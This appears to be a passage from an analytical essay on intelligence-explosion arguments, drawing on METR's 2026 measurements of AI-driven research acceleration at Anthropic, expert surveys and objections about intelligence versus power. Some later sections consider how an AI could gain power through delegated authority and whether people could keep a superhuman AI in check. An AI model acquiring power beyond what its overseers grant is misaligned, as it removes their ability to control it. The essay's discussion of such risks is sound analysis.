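If the first doubling takes 12 months and k is 1.5, the next two take 9 months and just under 7 months. If this continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, which is impossible, so physical limits or a shortage of some resource would stop them at some point. If k is 3, the next two doublings take 18 and 27 months, so progress slows down even though AI does all the research and each generation is better. In 1996, Eliezer Yudkowsky described a runaway increase in computing speed with doublings after two years, one year, six months and so on, which in effect sets k at 1.

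Thorstad objects that k is probably too high, or soon would be. The history of chips partly supports him, because finding each improvement took more and more people. But chips kept improving because the industry hired those people, and AI could supply extra researchers much faster than universities do. These AI researchers would also need chips for their experiments, but the model leaves this out by assuming that a better AI speeds up everything. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months. Whether a model produces this result depends largely on the size of k and the importance of bottlenecks, and neither can be worked out by reasoning alone.

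### METR's measurements at Anthropic

The best evidence so far comes from METR's 11-week examination of Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and staff, and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

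The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Rodriguez adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. METR tentatively estimates that about 80% of the acceleration now comes from Anthropic's use of AI. On the simplest reading, scores would have risen about 1.2 times as fast as before without that help.

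*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. All these figures are above 1, but a speed-up of 1.1 would hardly support talk of an explosion. The figures also share the weakness Chalmers identified, because "twice as fast" means twice as many points per year on a particular index, and an index with a different scale might show a different change. They also concern tasks with clear answers, and METR's own tests suggest that models are worse at work that calls for judgement.

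The employees gave much higher figures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls and interviews, staff who used the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had said a few months earlier. In May, METR (2026) had already found that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence, because the sample was small, the questions were framed in a way that could affect the answers, and people have difficulty judging such things accurately. The two numbers could be compatible, though. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, overall progress would double.

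METR did not see any bottleneck that would stop further acceleration within 12 months. This conclusion bears directly on Thorstad's objection, but METR was not confident in it and had changed its mind several times as more information came in. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That may be a good reason, but it means outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning and have to rely largely on its judgement.

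### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's safety policy sets its threshold for AI-driven acceleration at a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings what would otherwise have taken two. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the speed-up, and likely that the trend would lead to even greater acceleration. The policy applies whether Anthropic observes such a doubling or expects one.

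Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares two statements Anthropic later made about the threshold. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. The next day, it told investors it had determined that the threshold was met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the research is going.

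The claim of a doubling rests on observations, which put the acceleration close to a factor of 2. Anthropic's August risk report put it below 2, and METR worked out from the private version that the figure was 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned against this. The later data don't settle whether the true value is above or below 2 either, because the confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8.

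It is also reasonable to use a forecast to decide when to take precautions, because benchmarks measure finished models and so show a faster pace only after the research has happened. Anthropic acknowledged on 2 November that it had not noticed a significant past acceleration until afterwards. Anthropic's forecast is much weaker as evidence that AI will keep accelerating, because the company has not said which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects or when.

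Tech Trenches treats Anthropic's warnings as the kind people have heard since 2019, and complains that outsiders cannot verify the company's latest announcement, a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model. The complaint is fair, but it applies less to the measurements of acceleration, because METR examined the underlying data. Anthropic had also disclosed the delay to investors, and the same article concedes that a company takes a legal risk if it puts a false statement in its prospectus.

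### From intelligence to power

In their 2025 essay on AI as a "normal technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a system could be vastly more intelligent than people and still have little influence. They distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. People have more power than their Stone Age ancestors mainly because of technology and institutions, since human brains have changed little. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that societies can limit what AI does by limiting its access and authority, however capable it becomes. They also doubt that AI will ever be much better than well-equipped people at tasks such as forecasting elections, where much of the outcome is unpredictable.

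This is a strong objection to treating power as an automatic result of intelligence. But technology and institutions are products of intelligence, so an AI that was far better at science might also acquire better tools. Limits on an AI's authority also work only if people keep them in place. Companies have commercial reasons to hand over more work, so an AI could gain power without seizing it. Anthropic warns in its filing that, as its AI speeds up its research, the company "may lose visibility across certain processes" in ways that could become hard for anyone to understand and control.

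Klotz grants that general intelligence has given humans extraordinary power but asks whether it helps a species last. Horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, and clever species have not been more likely to survive mass extinctions. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since horseshoe crabs are a lineage of several genera and *Homo sapiens* is a single species. It also concerns millions of years, whereas people who worry about superintelligence have decades in mind, and a species could dominate all others in that time even if it eventually died out.

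### Expert surveys and missed dates

Experts' estimates of how likely superintelligence is depend as much on the wording of the question as on their opinion of AI. Klotz cites an older survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, in which the median researcher gave human-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by 2040 to 2050. The survey defined "human-level" as able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

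In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers to forecast when machines would outperform people. The combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047 that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and a 50% chance by 2116 that people could build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply.

The second date makes little sense given the first. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every job, and full automation should be possible by 2047 at the latest. Slow adoption can't explain the 69-year gap, because both questions were only about what would be feasible. Perhaps respondents pictured puzzles and chores when they read "every task", but surgeons and judges when they read "every occupation". The answers were also unstable. They had been 2060 and 2164 when the same two questions were asked a year earlier.

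All these answers predate reasoning models, so they are now mostly of historical interest. They were also not forecasts of superintelligence, because a machine could do every task slightly better than people without greatly exceeding them at any.

Some forecasters have expected advances in AI too early, and others too late. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and Yudkowsky once expected the singularity by 2021 but later dropped that estimate. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, and Chen and colleagues think it took half that time. Mowshowitz notes that, more recently, METR's team did not expect to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

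The predictions with failed dates were clearly testable, so the charge that they can't be tested is wrong. Versions without dates are harder to test. Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, and his claims hold only if no war, disaster or deliberate ban gets in the way, so nobody alive could refute them. But individual steps of the argument could be shown to be wrong much sooner. If AI took over most of the research at a leading company and progress did not speed up, this would be strong evidence for diminishing returns or bottlenecks, and it might take only a few years to find out.

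### From one doubling to an explosion

An intelligence explosion requires the pace of progress to keep rising, and METR found that it had risen once, in October 2025. This finding is compatible with k below 2, in which case progress keeps accelerating, but also with a single jump, after which Anthropic continues at twice the old pace for years.

Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, based on Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. This prediction about AI's ability to design AI is testable, and recent trends make it worth taking seriously. Even if it comes true, improvements might then become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. METR's judgement about bottlenecks covers only the next 12 months, so any claim about whether AI will later surpass people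 as far as people surpass mice depends on extrapolation. The evidence on whether people could keep an AI far beyond human level in check is weaker still, because no such AI has existed.

The probability of the conclusion is the product of the probabilities of the four steps, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. Someone who gives each step a 90% chance should give the conclusion 66%, while someone who gives each step 70% should give it 24%. Small disagreements about each step can therefore lead to a large disagreement about the conclusion. Someone could also give the first three steps 90% each but agree with Narayanan and Kapoor enough to give the last one 30%. That person should think superintelligence is likely (73%) but that its intelligence is unlikely to bring it the power people fear (22%).
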